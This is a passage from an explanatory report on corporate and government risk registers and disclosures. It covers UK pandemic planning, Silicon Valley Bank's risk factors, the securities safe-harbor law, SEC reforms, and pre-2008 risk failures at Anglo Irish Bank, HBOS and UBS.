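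The officials' focus on influenza was partly defensible. Experts across the Western world agreed that influenza was the greatest pandemic threat, and the Inquiry accepts that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that nobody can plan for everything and that her staff did not have the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. The plan was to prepare for influenza and adapt if a different pandemic came.

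Adapting was hard because the two entries rested on different assumptions about what the government could do. For influenza, planners assumed that huge numbers of people would fall ill and concentrated on coping with the consequences. For a new disease, the 2019 assessment assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control while it was still small. So although the government had planned for an outbreak on the scale of COVID-19, it had no scenario in which it tried to stop one. The Inquiry found that it had therefore not properly considered the testing, tracing and isolation it would need.

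The assessments also left out the damage the response could do. UK economic output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. A government board later called the lack of any full risk assessment for such measures "a significant gap".

Even the plan listed for the smaller risk may never have existed. From 2008 to 2019, the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for it, received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use, and was not satisfied that there had ever been a national plan.

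The wording could also become vaguer over time. In 2014 the Welsh Government's corporate risk register gave pandemic influenza as one of five examples of national hazards. By 2019 the phrase "disruption event" had replaced all five. It covers COVID-19 but is too vague to have helped anyone prepare for it.

### Silicon Valley Bank's last annual report

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its parent company filed its last annual report on February 24, 2023, and regulators closed the bank 14 days later, on March 10.

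SVB had taken in large deposits while interest rates were very low and had put much of the money into long-term bonds. When rates rise, older bonds that pay less lose value, although a bank that holds them until they mature gets its money back. If depositors want their money sooner, the bank may have to sell the bonds at a loss. On March 8 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after that.

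SVB Financial Group's *Form 10-K* (2023) contained a warning about nearly every part of the bank's failure. The next table compares some of these warnings with findings from the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The figures on uninsured deposits come from another chapter of the review, *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

| Subject | Warning in the annual report | What the Federal Reserve found |
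|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Rising rates had reduced the value of some of its securities and might continue to | SVB had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and had removed hedges against rising rates |
| Deposits | Lower deposits might force it to look for other funding | About 94% of deposits were above the insured limit, compared with 41% at other large banks |
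| Access to cash | A loss of confidence among depositors could make funding harder to get | SVB had repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests since July 2022 |
| Risk management | An ineffective framework could weaken its ability to limit losses | SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks |

If a listed risk only has to be in the same class as the harm to count as a match, SVB's coverage was nearly perfect. The warnings were also near the top of its summary of risk factors, where interest rates came fifth and liquidity sixth out of 38 entries. However, SVB grouped the entries by type, so their order does not reveal much about what it considered urgent.

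Neither entry connected the fall in bond values to a run by depositors. The interest-rate entry was mainly about the gap between what the bank earned on its assets and what it paid for its funding. It mentioned unrealised losses on the bonds SVB meant to hold to maturity, but the only consequence it gave was that they might make the company harder to buy. The liquidity entry mentioned a possible loss of confidence, but gave no figure for uninsured deposits and did not describe many customers withdrawing at once. Uninsured depositors have the strongest reason to withdraw early, because they may lose money if their deposits are still there when the bank fails.

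The two entries also didn't indicate how large the danger was, though anyone could have estimated it from figures elsewhere in the report. SVB held a little over $90 billion of bonds that it meant to keep until maturity. Their average duration was 6.2 years, which means that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would reduce their value by about 6.2%. A rise of three points would therefore reduce it by about $17 billion, which is more than the bank's $16.0 billion of shareholders' equity, the money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any.

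SVB could have warned that a three-point rise in interest rates could wipe out its equity if it had to sell its bonds. That would have been far more useful than any of the 38 risk factors it listed. Some investors worked this out. Bets against SVB's shares had been increasing since April 2022, and the *Financial Times* reported on the bank's large bond portfolio two days before the filing. But on March 1, 2023, 23 of the 24 analysts who covered the company still recommended buying or holding its shares.

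Managers had better information than the public, since they had seen the breached limits and the failed tests. They responded to the breach in April 2022 by changing the assumptions in the bank's model about how long deposits would stay. This lowered the measured risk without changing the actual risk. They also switched to easier assumptions in the liquidity tests. The board did not get a proper account of the liquidity problems until November 2022.

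SVB therefore failed because of a risk that it had listed and measured, and that its supervisors had warned it about. Its failure casts much more doubt on whether listing a risk leads to action than on whether companies can name their risks.

### What companies changed after the tariffs of April 2025

COVID-19 and the run on SVB both developed too quickly for the annual reporting cycle. The SEC's required quarterly updates are meant to cover such cases.

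On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. Kingsley and Jaconi's *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility*, a February 2026 summary of research by the accounting firm Deloitte and the USC Marshall School of Business, covers the next quarterly reports from 427 companies in the S&P 500. In those reports, 333 companies (78%) reported no changes to their risk factors. About two-thirds of the 333 stated that nothing material had changed, and about 8% left out the risk section.

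The other 94 companies made changes. Thirty republished their whole risk section with amendments, and 64 added between one and seven separate risk factors. Eighty-one of the 94, or 19% of all the companies reviewed, mentioned trade policy.

The 333 companies were not necessarily all negligent. Some large companies import very little. Others had published their annual reports only a few weeks earlier, when tariffs were already in the news, and had probably warned about them there. The SEC also discourages companies from repeating risk factors unnecessarily in quarterly reports, so a company whose existing wording covered the tariffs could argue that it was doing what the regulator wanted.

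This is a good argument if the earlier wording was specific. A company that wrote in February "a 25% tariff on Chinese parts would cost us $200 million a year" had little to add in May except that the tariff had arrived. But a company can word a risk so vaguely that it never has to update it. The sentence "changes in trade policy could increase our costs" was just as true after April 2 as before, even though both the likelihood and the probable cost had changed enormously.

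Kingsley and Jaconi's count does not separate companies that used specific wording from those that used vague wording. To do that, someone would have to compare each company's February text with its actual exposure to tariffs. Filzen's results on quarterly updates suggest the comparison would be worthwhile.

### Entries that appear after the event

Companies readily write about a shock once it has happened. Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *The Spread of COVID-19 Disclosures*, searched the filings of 3,644 US listed companies from January to May 2020 and found that 99.6% had mentioned the pandemic. Moderna mentioned it early, on January 22, because it was developing a vaccine, and Starbucks followed on January 28 because of its cafés in China.

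Compared with 21% in 2018, this suggests that nearly four in five companies began writing about pandemics only during one. The true share could be somewhat different, since the 2020 search covered more kinds of filing, included text outside the risk section and counted words such as "lockdown". But the jump is too large for those differences to explain most of it. *COVID-19 Drives 600% Increase in Disease-Related Risk Factors*, by Intelligize, a company that sells tools for searching filings, also reports a large increase.

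Research by Chen and co-authors, cited in Histen's *Taking Information Seriously* (2022), shows that companies also wrote more about cybersecurity after they had suffered a data breach. The British government added broader pandemic scenarios to its classified assessment in 2022.

Late entries can still be useful, because another pandemic or breach is quite possible. Some of the companies that wrote most about disease in 2018 seem to have added their entries after an earlier outbreak, and so had them in place before the next one. The four that used the search terms most often, including the KFC operator Yum China, all did most of their business in Asia, where SARS had done the most damage.

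The drawback is that such a list best describes the previous shock. SVB's last annual report, for example, had one entry on the COVID-19 pandemic and another on the risks of employees working from home.

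## Why are disclosed risk lists so long and so general?

SVB's annual report listed 38 risks, but not the risk that a plausible rise in interest rates could wipe out the bank's equity. Many large US companies write similar risk sections. One reason is that the section also protects a company from shareholder lawsuits, and a long list of loosely worded risks seems to do this better than a short list of exact ones.

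### The protection that warnings provide

Suppose a company forecasts that its sales will grow by 20%, but they grow by only 5%. The share price drops by a third, and shareholders sue, claiming the forecast misled them. In 1995 Congress was concerned that lawsuits like this were discouraging managers from publishing forecasts, so it passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The Act contains a safe harbor that shields a company from liability for a forecast if the company identifies it as forward-looking and accompanies it with "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the results turn out differently.

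If the warnings are good enough, the judge typically dismisses the claim early, without asking what the managers believed when they made the forecast. If they are not, the company may still win, but only after an inquiry into what its managers knew, which can involve an expensive search through internal documents.

In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2014) note that the congressional report accompanying the Act ruled out boilerplate, and that a company does not have to list every risk, or even the one that eventually made its forecast wrong. Courts have refused protection to warnings that were cursory, too cryptic for an average investor, or not updated when the risks changed.

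Companies still have good reasons to list everything. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", so a company can't be sure its warnings are adequate until a judge has ruled on them. Courts have also read "accompanied by" loosely, so a press release or investor call can refer back to the risk section in the latest filing. One list therefore has to cover every forecast the company makes that year. The law does not require a complete list, but Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, found that the reason judges gave most often for ruling warnings inadequate was that the company had left out a material risk.

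Companies also have a financial incentive to add entries. Suppose that an extra paragraph costs $5,000 in lawyers' time and that losing the safe harbor would cost $20 million. The paragraph is worth writing if it has at least a 1 in 4,000 chance of preserving the safe harbor. Almost any risk a lawyer can think of meets that standard, and the burden of reading the longer list falls on investors, not the company.

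### Disclosure before and after 2005

From 1996 to 2005, most companies could choose whether to include a risk factors section in their annual reports, and the safe harbor was an important reason to do so. The SEC then made the section compulsory. Nelson and Pritchard used this change to study how the threat of lawsuits affects what companies write. They compared companies at high risk of a securities fraud class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a group of shareholders, with companies at low risk.

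The study covered annual reports from 1996 to 2010 and measured the number of words about risk, how closely the text resembled the previous year's, and how hard it was to read. The researchers measured readability with the Fog index, which is higher for texts with longer sentences and more long words.

While disclosure was voluntary, companies more likely to face a lawsuit wrote more about risk, revised it more from year to year and used more readable language. So the threat of lawsuits does not simply produce boilerplate. After 2005, companies less likely to be sued also wrote more, revised more and used clearer language. The two groups became more alike, although the companies at higher risk of a lawsuit still wrote significantly more.

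Nelson and Pritchard also tested whether the text helped predict how volatile a company's shares would be in the following year and how strongly they would move with the market. In the voluntary period, text from high-risk companies was significantly more informative than text from low-risk companies. After the SEC's rule, the difference was no longer statistically detectable. The rule may have forced the low-risk companies to catch up. A warning may also reveal more when a company has chosen to give it, in which case the high-risk companies' warnings became less informative once everyone had to publish them.

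None of the three measures captures how specific the warnings are. A company could reword "changes in demand may affect our results" every year, in short and simple sentences, and do well on two of the measures.

### What judges and regulators accept

Cazier and colleagues tested specificity directly. They read more than 500 court opinions from 1996 to 2015 on whether to dismiss lawsuits over forward-looking statements. For their main analysis, they used the 144 lawsuits from 2006 onwards in which a judge explicitly ruled on the company's warnings and the necessary data were available. These lawsuits involved 231 annual reports.

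A second sample, of 33,725 annual reports, shows how the SEC reacts. SEC staff review every listed company's filings at least once every three years and send a comment letter if they find a problem. In this sample, 1,607 reports (5%) drew a letter about risk factors.

The researchers measured each risk section's length and its specificity, defined as the share of its words that named a particular person, organisation, place, date or amount. They also measured how much of the text consisted of sentences built from phrases common in the company's industry. The next table compares a risk section a quarter of the way up the range on each measure with one three-quarters of the way up.

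| Difference in the risk section | Chance that a judge rules it inadequate | Chance of an SEC letter about it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 7.6% lower | No detectable difference |
| Less specific | 13.7% lower | No clear difference |
| More standard wording | No detectable difference | About 0.5% lower |

Judges were therefore more lenient towards the kind of disclosure that Congress and the SEC had told companies to avoid. Some of the opinions suggest how this happens. In dismissing a case against Motorola, one judge noted approvingly that the company's risk factors extended "beyond eight pages". Another judge accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to wording that an appeals court had already approved. It is sensible for companies to copy approved wording and for judges to follow precedent, but neither has to check whether the wording describes the company.

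The SEC's staff seem to have a similar habit, though its effect is small. They specialise by industry, so wording they have seen in 50 other filings may look normal to them. When they do write to a company, they most often complain that its disclosures are too general, but they rarely ask for a shorter list. In a random sample of 200 letters, the staff asked for an additional risk factor in 57 and for a deletion in only seven.

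Accountants help spread the standard wording. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and colleagues that the firm keeps a database of companies' risk factors and the SEC's letters about them, and uses it to help clients write their own risk factors.

The court results deserve some caution. The study covered only 144 lawsuits, and the link with length weakened once the researchers allowed for the subjects that each risk section covered. Companies with long, general warnings may also have had better warnings in ways that the study did not measure. Because every company in the sample had already been sued, the study could not show whether exact warnings discourage shareholders from suing.

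The link between specificity and unfavourable rulings came mainly from the names of people, organisations and places, and much less from figures and dates. This weakens the excuse that lawyers make companies write vaguely. On this evidence, a company has some legal reason not to name a troubled supplier, but little reason not to state how much it would lose if the supplier failed.

### Who gains from specific warnings?

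Hope, Hu and Lu, who developed this measure of specificity, found that when a company's risk section was more specific, the market reacted more strongly, as mentioned earlier, and analysts were better able to judge how risky the company was. The risk section was less specific than other parts of the same annual report, so the companies could evidently be specific when they wanted to.

Specific warnings help investors but can hurt the company by lowering its share price. They can also help the company's opponents. Suppose a manufacturer discloses that a single factory in Malaysia makes a part it cannot get elsewhere. A rival now knows which factory to buy, and the factory's owner knows it can raise its price. If the factory later closes, shareholders can use the warning as evidence that managers knew of the danger and did nothing.

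General wording avoids these problems, and the company's own managers lose nothing by it if their internal register contains the exact version. General wording can also be more honest. The UK government gave a very specific estimate that a new infectious disease would kill 200 people, when officials would have done better to write that they did not know.

These are good reasons for leaving out some details, but they do not apply to cases like SVB. The figures behind the missing warning were already public, so stating it would have made the danger easier to see without revealing anything new to competitors.

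Public filings are therefore an unreliable guide to what companies know about their risks. A vague entry may summarise a detailed internal analysis, or the company may have considered the risk no further, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

### Warning of something that has already happened

The safe harbor covers statements about the future, not existing facts, so it may not protect a company that writes "we may suffer a data breach" when it knows it has already had one.

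In March 2018, staff at Google found and fixed a flaw in Google+, its social network, that had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that security problems could damage its reputation and business. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet stated that its risk factors had not materially changed and did not mention the flaw. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed it that October, and shareholders sued.

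A trial judge dismissed the case, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived much of it. The court held that a warning about what "could" happen can mislead investors if the event has already happened. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alphabet's appeal, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay $350 million to settle. Part of the problem was Alphabet's statement in its quarterly reporting that nothing material had changed. Such a statement can look safe, and many companies made a similar one after the tariffs of April 2025.

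Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders might gain improper access to users' data or misuse it, and that this could harm its business. By then it had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained many users' data in breach of Facebook's rules. The press had reported part of the story in 2015, but Facebook's shares did not fall sharply until fuller reports appeared in March 2018.

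In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that shareholders could sue over the warning because it presented a type of data misuse as hypothetical when it had already occurred. The dissenting judge argued that the warning was about harm to Facebook's business, which had not yet occurred when the company filed the report. The judges therefore disagreed about whether the entry predicted the misuse itself or its consequence for the business.

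The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 and dismissed it two weeks later, stating only that it should not have taken the case. The dismissal let the shareholders' lawsuit continue, but there is still no national rule. In 2015 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had taken a view much more favorable to companies, reasoning that investors would not treat a warning about future harm as a report on the present.

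The easiest way for a company to comply with the Ninth Circuit's rulings is to write that it "has experienced, and may again experience" such incidents. That statement is true of nearly every large company and not very informative. Deloitte and USC Marshall's *Many S&P 500 companies disclosed they have not experienced past material cybersecurity incidents* (2023) examined the risk sections of 440 large companies, all of which discussed cybersecurity. Only 47 described a specific incident of their own, and four of those called it material. Another 179 stated that they had never had a material incident or had not had one recently, while more than half did not say whether they had had one.

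Hit rates from public filings are too high to the extent that they include risks that had already materialised when the company listed them. Facebook already knew about the misuse when it published its 2016 report, but it did not foresee how people would react. A researcher who checked that report against the events of 2018 would probably still count the entry as an accurate prediction.

### The 2020 amendments

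In 2020 the SEC tried to make risk sections shorter and more specific. It replaced a requirement to discuss the "most significant" factors with one to discuss "material" factors. It also required companies to group risks under headings, put generic risks at the end, and add a summary of no more than two pages if the section exceeded 15 pages.

Deloitte and USC Marshall compared the same 440 companies before and after the change:

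| | Before | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pages | About 12 | About 13 | About 13.5 | About 13.5 |
| Average number of risk factors | Just over 31 | Just over 31 | Just under 31.5 | Just over 31.5 |
| Companies with a summary | – | 22% | 24% | 24% |

The number of risk factors barely changed, so most of the growth came from longer entries. Headings didn't help much either, since more than 75 companies put 20 or more risk factors under a single one. Nearly a third used the heading for general risks, commonly for risks such as cybersecurity and the loss of key staff.

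The page limit was too weak to have much effect, because the average company was already below it and a company above it could comply by adding a two-page summary. In a February speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, Atkins (2026) observed that many more companies had added a summary than had cut their text. The change from "most significant" to "material" may even have encouraged longer lists, since a company can have only a few most significant risks but any number of material ones. Above all, the amendments did not change the safe harbor, so a company that shortened its list still took on a legal risk for no obvious benefit.

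The rule may not have caused all of the growth. The three years after the change included much of the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and a sharp rise in interest rates, all of which gave companies more risks to disclose. The rule applied to everyone at the same time, so there is no comparison group to show how long the lists would have become without it.

### Proposals in 2026

In the same speech, Atkins described risk factors as "written by lawyers for lawyers" and suggested two reforms. In the first, the SEC or the company itself would publish a separate list of risks that apply to most businesses, such as natural disasters and new legislation. Companies could then refer to that list instead of repeating it.

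A shared list of common risks would shorten companies' disclosures. But the same hazard can affect companies very differently, as the pandemic did restaurants and food manufacturers in 2020. If the shared list included "pandemic", a company could disclose the risk by referring to the list, without considering how long it could survive without customers. Foley & Lardner also caution that the idea depends on investors being able to find the list and trusting that companies have not used it to hide anything.

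Atkins's other suggestion was a new safe harbor, under which a company would not be liable for failing to mention the effects of well-publicised events that are likely to affect most companies. This looks more promising because it would remove a reason for writing generic entries. The difficulty would be deciding which effects are general. Tariffs affect most companies, but a company that imports all its products from one country faces a particular risk, which a badly drafted rule might let it omit.

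Neither idea appears to have become a formal proposal by early December 2026. The SEC proposed new rules for executive pay on November 13, but according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), those concern a different part of the disclosure rules, and companies must follow the existing requirements in the meantime.

A broader SEC proposal from May, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), would let most companies leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports. Companies would generally have to meet the full disclosure requirements only if their publicly held shares were worth at least $2 billion and they had been reporting to the SEC for at least five years. The share of companies allowed to omit risk factors would rise from about 44% to about 81%, although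 that 81% accounts for only about 6.5% of the market by value. The public comment period ended on July 20, and the SEC does not appear to have adopted the proposal since.

The SEC argues that lower costs would encourage more companies to go public and stay public, and that the companies that matter most to investors would still have to disclose everything. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler rules but opposed this version in a letter to the SEC. He argued that Congress had intended lighter requirements as a temporary stage for young companies, and that the proposal would make them permanent for any company that stayed below the threshold.

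Nelson and Pritchard's results suggest that if the SEC adopted the proposal, companies that fear lawsuits would probably go on publishing long lists, because the safe harbor would still exist. The companies most likely to stop, or to let their lists go stale, would be those that wrote little before 2005 because they saw little danger of a lawsuit. Some of them may still face serious risks, because a company's chance of being sued by shareholders is a poor measure of its other risks, such as a factory fire.

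## What did banks' risk lists say before the 2008 crisis?

Many of the world's largest banks lost enormous sums in 2007 and 2008, even though taking risks is their business and they employ whole departments to measure them. US house prices fell, securities built from US mortgages lost much of their value, and investors who could no longer tell which banks were sound stopped lending to them. At most of the banks described below, somebody had written down the main danger beforehand, but managers had usually underestimated how bad it could get or carried on anyway.

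Hardly any complete risk registers from before the crisis are public, so the evidence comes mostly from supervisors' reviews, surveys of bankers and board papers quoted by inquiries. The closest thing to a published register is a volume of internal papers from Anglo Irish Bank, an Irish property lender that collapsed in the crisis. The volume, part of the Oireachtas Banking Inquiry's *Report of the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis* (2016), has extracts from a risk appetite statement of May 2007 and a risk management report of August 2008, but no complete register.

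A former chair of Anglo's risk committee told the Oireachtas (2015), the Irish parliament, that the committee and the board considered "a comprehensive listing of all anticipated risks" every year. At each committee meeting, managers reported on their plan for reducing those risks, and outside consultants reviewed the bank's risk management in 2003 and 2006. This is roughly what official guidance on registers recommends.

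But a later report found that Anglo's board was unaware of the significant risks in growing its loan book, according to The Irish Times' *Only handful of management knew all of bank's activities*. Loans to the 20 largest customers made up half of the Irish book. The two accounts can both be true, because a list can include every risk without showing directors how much they could lose.

In 2003 a consultant interviewed 11 of Anglo's directors, and some wondered how the bank would survive a downturn or a major shock. Others thought its managers were good enough to cope with one, and most expected the bank to keep doubling in size every three years.

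A risk list can fail in three ways. A harm may be *not listed*. It may be *listed but misjudged*, meaning that the entry is badly wrong about its likelihood, size or consequences. Or it may be *listed and not acted on*, meaning that managers had a roughly correct description of the risk but did too little about it. Better estimates would help with the second failure but not the third.

### HBOS and the money it borrowed

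Halifax, a mortgage lender, merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 to form HBOS, one of the UK's largest banks. In the autumn of 2008, HBOS needed a government rescue and a takeover by Lloyds TSB. *The failure of HBOS plc*, published in 2015 by the UK's two main financial regulators, the FCA and the PRA, is the fullest account of the bank's internal papers.

HBOS lent far more than its customers deposited and covered the difference with wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from other institutions and markets. It had to replace this borrowing as it fell due, so it depended on investors continuing to lend.

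The board knew this. According to the minutes of its March 2005 meeting, HBOS was "structurally illiquid", and each year's funding plan noted that the bank's reliance on wholesale markets was growing. But managers saw this reliance mainly as an obstacle to expansion. In papers for a January 2007 board away day, the chief executive, Andy Hornby, listed over-reliance on wholesale funding among the weaknesses that could stop HBOS from growing faster than its competitors. Phil Hodkinson, then finance director, later confirmed that the frequent references to funding concerned the bank's ability to grow in five to ten years' time, not an immediate threat.

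So HBOS had the right subject on its list, with the wrong consequence beside it:

| | The risk as HBOS treated it | The risk that materialised |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Investors will not lend us much more | Investors stop lending to us |
| Consequence | We grow more slowly | We cannot repay our debts |
| Natural response | Find more investors and borrow for longer | Lend less, so that we need to borrow less |

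The regulators identified three possible responses: slowing lending, attracting more deposits or borrowing for longer periods. HBOS concentrated on deposits and longer borrowing, both of which were sensible. But it planned for deposits to grow more slowly than loans, so it still needed more wholesale funding every year.

In 2006 HBOS's treasury department warned that in 2009 the bank would reach the limit of what it could borrow. By May 2007 the department reported good progress in raising that limit, which meant HBOS could borrow even more from investors who might withdraw their money. On a typical register this would still count as a successful response, and the owner of the risk might have lowered its rating.

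Borrowing for longer gave the bank more time, but large amounts still fell due together. When the crisis came, the markets for longer-term loans reacted first.

In September 2007, depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a smaller UK mortgage lender that, like HBOS, relied on wholesale funding. A new contingency group then advised HBOS to lend less, and senior managers agreed to do so "without spooking the market". This was much harder than it would have been in 2005. The bank had already promised loans to some customers, it could no longer sell loans on to other lenders as planned, and a sudden halt might have alarmed the investors it depended on. The corporate division, which lent to businesses, did not effectively close to new business until March 2008.

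HBOS listed liquidity risk, the risk of being unable to pay its debts as they fell due, but misjudged it. The misjudgement was common, since many regulators and economists believed that financial innovation had made the system safer. But HBOS relied on wholesale funding more than other large UK banks did, and its board was told so in May 2007. John Mack, a former treasurer of Bank of America, joined the board that month and told the chairman and chief executive that he was concerned about the bank's liquidity.

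### Property loans in two divisions

HBOS's corporate division lent heavily to commercial property companies, while its retail division lent to landlords who bought homes to let. A property slump could hurt both, but HBOS had almost no way to consider the two risks together because each division set its own limits and reported its own risks.

Suppose two divisions of a bank each estimate a 5% chance of losing £2 billion. If the losses are unrelated, the bank has a 0.25% chance of suffering both and losing £4 billion. If the same slump would cause both, the chance is close to 5%, or about 20 times as high. The bank can therefore be badly wrong about its most serious risk even if each division's entry on the risk list is accurate.

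In early 2005, HBOS set up a committee to look for connected risks across the group, but the committee met only once. Jo Dawson, the first group risk director, told the regulators that the bank did not have reliable enough data for the committee to do its job. The minutes record no discussion of this problem, and they show that the committee planned to meet every two months.

In May 2006 another committee asked for HBOS's total exposure to property. Several parts of the business could not supply the figures, and staff concluded that this difficulty was the most significant finding. They had filled some of the gaps by July, but many remained, and HBOS never had a complete total. The committee sent the paper to Hornby and Hodkinson to inform the next business plan, but the plan had no strategy for improving the data.

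The bank also misjudged the risk of the loans it knew about. Managers acknowledged that it had a lot of commercial property but called it the "best asset class in terms of credit experience". Few of the loans had gone bad, but that is weak evidence of safety when property prices are rising, because a borrower in trouble can usually sell the building or refinance with another lender. When the bank re-examined part of its property portfolio in early 2008, the share of loans larger than the value of the property behind them rose from 4% to 14%.

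Board papers from May 2007 described commercial property as overvalued and predicted that prices might "reverse slightly during 2008/09". That September, after some rival banks had stopped lending, the corporate division saw a chance to gain an advantage over them. In January 2008 its chief executive, Peter Cummings, reported that its commercial property lending had grown very modestly compared with its peers' and that it had very limited exposure to development. The division's total lending had grown by 22% in 2007, and it had lent almost £10 billion to property developers and housebuilders.

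The supervisor's list had a similar fault. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated HBOS at the time, used a simple scoring tool to decide how much extra capital banks needed if their loans were too concentrated. The FSA set this at £0.8 billion for HBOS. The bank's largest corporate exposure was £2.3 billion, so losing half of it would have cost £1.15 billion and used up all the extra capital.

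HBOS listed its concentration in commercial property as a risk but misjudged it. It did not list the connection between the two divisions' loans in a form the board could have acted on.

### Warnings about growth

HBOS was expanding fastest abroad, mainly in Ireland and Australia. Its business plan for 2007 to 2011 called for its international division to grow by 23% a year, compared with 8% in the UK.

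The bank's risk staff repeatedly warned that the division's controls were not keeping up. One particularly good warning, given to the board in May 2006, was that rapid growth and the large share of new loans in the Irish business could hide problems.

Rapid lending can make a bank look safer because new loans take time to go bad. A bank with £1 billion of loans, of which £40 million are in arrears, has an arrears rate of 4%. If it lends another £1 billion in a single year, and none of the new borrowers has had time to fall behind, the rate drops to 2%, even if the new loans are worse than the old ones.

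HBOS responded to some of these warnings by improving its systems. By the end of 2006 its auditor, KPMG, saw progress in Australia and good results in Ireland. But HBOS was still trying to bring its controls into line with its growth, and its targets required further growth. The FCA and PRA found that the warnings generally did not lead to significant restraint in the division's plans.

The boards of the Irish and Australian businesses also worried about rapid growth at first. They asked the parent company for guarantees and for confirmation that it was managing risk across the whole group, and received both. The regulators found no sign that the division or its businesses raised the subject with the HBOS board after that. The businesses had reasonably passed the risk up to head office, but head office did not have the data to see it as a whole.

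HBOS therefore listed the risk of growing too fast but did not act on it, or at least not enough. It treated its other limits in much the same way. When the corporate division reached its maximum for lending to an industry, the bank typically raised the maximum.

### The dispute over Paul Moore

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS in 2004. That November, the bank told him he was losing his job. He met the FSA in December and alleged that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job well and for raising concerns. He also told the FSA that staff in the retail division resisted challenge from his department, and that Dawson was not a suitable group risk director. Her background was in sales and she had no experience in risk.

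HBOS asked KPMG to investigate Moore's allegations. KPMG interviewed 28 people for about 80 hours in total and rejected the main allegations in April 2005. It found no evidence that Moore had been removed for doing his job too well, and attributed his departure largely to poor relationships with colleagues. It also considered Dawson suitable, provided that technical specialists supported her.

In 2015 the regulators called the choice of KPMG inappropriate, even by the standards of 2005. KPMG was the bank's auditor, Moore had once been a partner there, and one of the investigators had worked in the same team as him. However, Moore told the regulators that he had not objected to KPMG at the start, and the regulators thought the investigation seemed thorough. James Crosby, then chief executive, had complained that the investigators interviewed too many people and were needlessly hostile.

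KPMG also relied partly on the opinions of the bank's non-executive directors, who were strongly critical of Moore. He may have been difficult to work with, but one would also expect such criticism if HBOS disliked being challenged, so it does little to settle the dispute.

Some later evidence supports his general complaint. In March 2005 Angela Smith, another senior risk manager, told the FSA that the bank's leaders put little weight on improving risk management within the business. Smith had been a candidate for Dawson's job, which the FSA thought might have coloured her views. She left later that year. By early 2008 HBOS had appointed three group risk directors in a row who had no background in risk, and none stayed more than 18 months. Dawson later told a parliamentary commission that the risk department had influence but no veto.

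In 2004, however, Moore's complaint about resistance to challenge concerned the retail division, and he told the FSA that he had good relations with the others. HBOS's commercial property lending was in the corporate division, so his allegations that year did not identify the losses that followed. But he described a reason why warnings about those losses might fail, which registers rarely record. A company may list "ineffective risk management" in general terms, as SVB did, but a precise entry would have to name the managers who won't listen, and its author would probably need their approval.

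### How UBS lost sight of $50 billion

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down its investments by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. UBS did not understand how exposed it was to risky US mortgages until August 2007, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's public report on its investigation.

About half of the write-downs came from the safest-looking part of collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of loan-backed securities divided into layers. The bottom layer takes the first losses and pays the most interest. The top layer, called super senior, takes losses only after every layer below it has been wiped out. Rating agencies gave this layer their highest grade, AAA.

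UBS created CDOs and sold them to investors, but few investors wanted the super senior layers because they paid little. So UBS kept about $50 billion of these layers before the crisis.

These holdings then disappeared from the key risk reports in two ways. First, the bank's controllers gave so much weight to the AAA rating of super senior CDOs that these holdings added nothing to value at risk, an estimate of how much a bank might lose on its investments under fairly normal conditions, usually based on past price movements. This was like multiplying likelihood by impact with the likelihood set at zero, so the size of the holding no longer mattered.

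UBS's reports to senior managers also left out investments that it had hedged by buying protection against losses. Some of this protection covered only losses of up to 2–4% of the investments' value. If UBS held $1 billion of CDOs with a 4% limit on the protection, the reports would show no holding. A 30% fall in the CDOs' value would cost $300 million, of which the protection would pay only $40 million.

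A much cruder list, showing only the total amount the bank held of each investment, would have revealed the problem. Most business lines had no limit on that amount.

UBS had been cautious in other ways. It repeatedly refused its investment bank's requests to take more risk in certain kinds of lending. After heavy losses on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, it preferred securities it expected it could sell quickly to loans it would have to keep. This preference was a reasonable response to those losses, but it led the bank towards the investments that hurt it most in the 2008 crisis.

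Internal auditors warned a risk committee that highly rated CDOs could suddenly lose their protection in a falling market. The committee ordered a closer look at the investment bank's holdings, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. The bank's research analysts gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but they too did not expect AAA securities to suffer losses.

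Risk controllers at UBS sincerely believed that the CDOs were safe, and the Commission found no evidence that they had recognised the danger and ignored it. The managers responsible had considered asking for permission to hold more. Because the controllers misjudged the danger, it was missing from the reports that senior managers relied on, whereas senior managers at HBOS read about the danger but misunderstood it.

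### What some of UBS's rivals did differently

The Commission agreed with the findings of the Senior Supervisors Group, financial regulators who had reported in March 2008 on the causes of such write-downs. It also briefly contrasted UBS with its competitors on two points.

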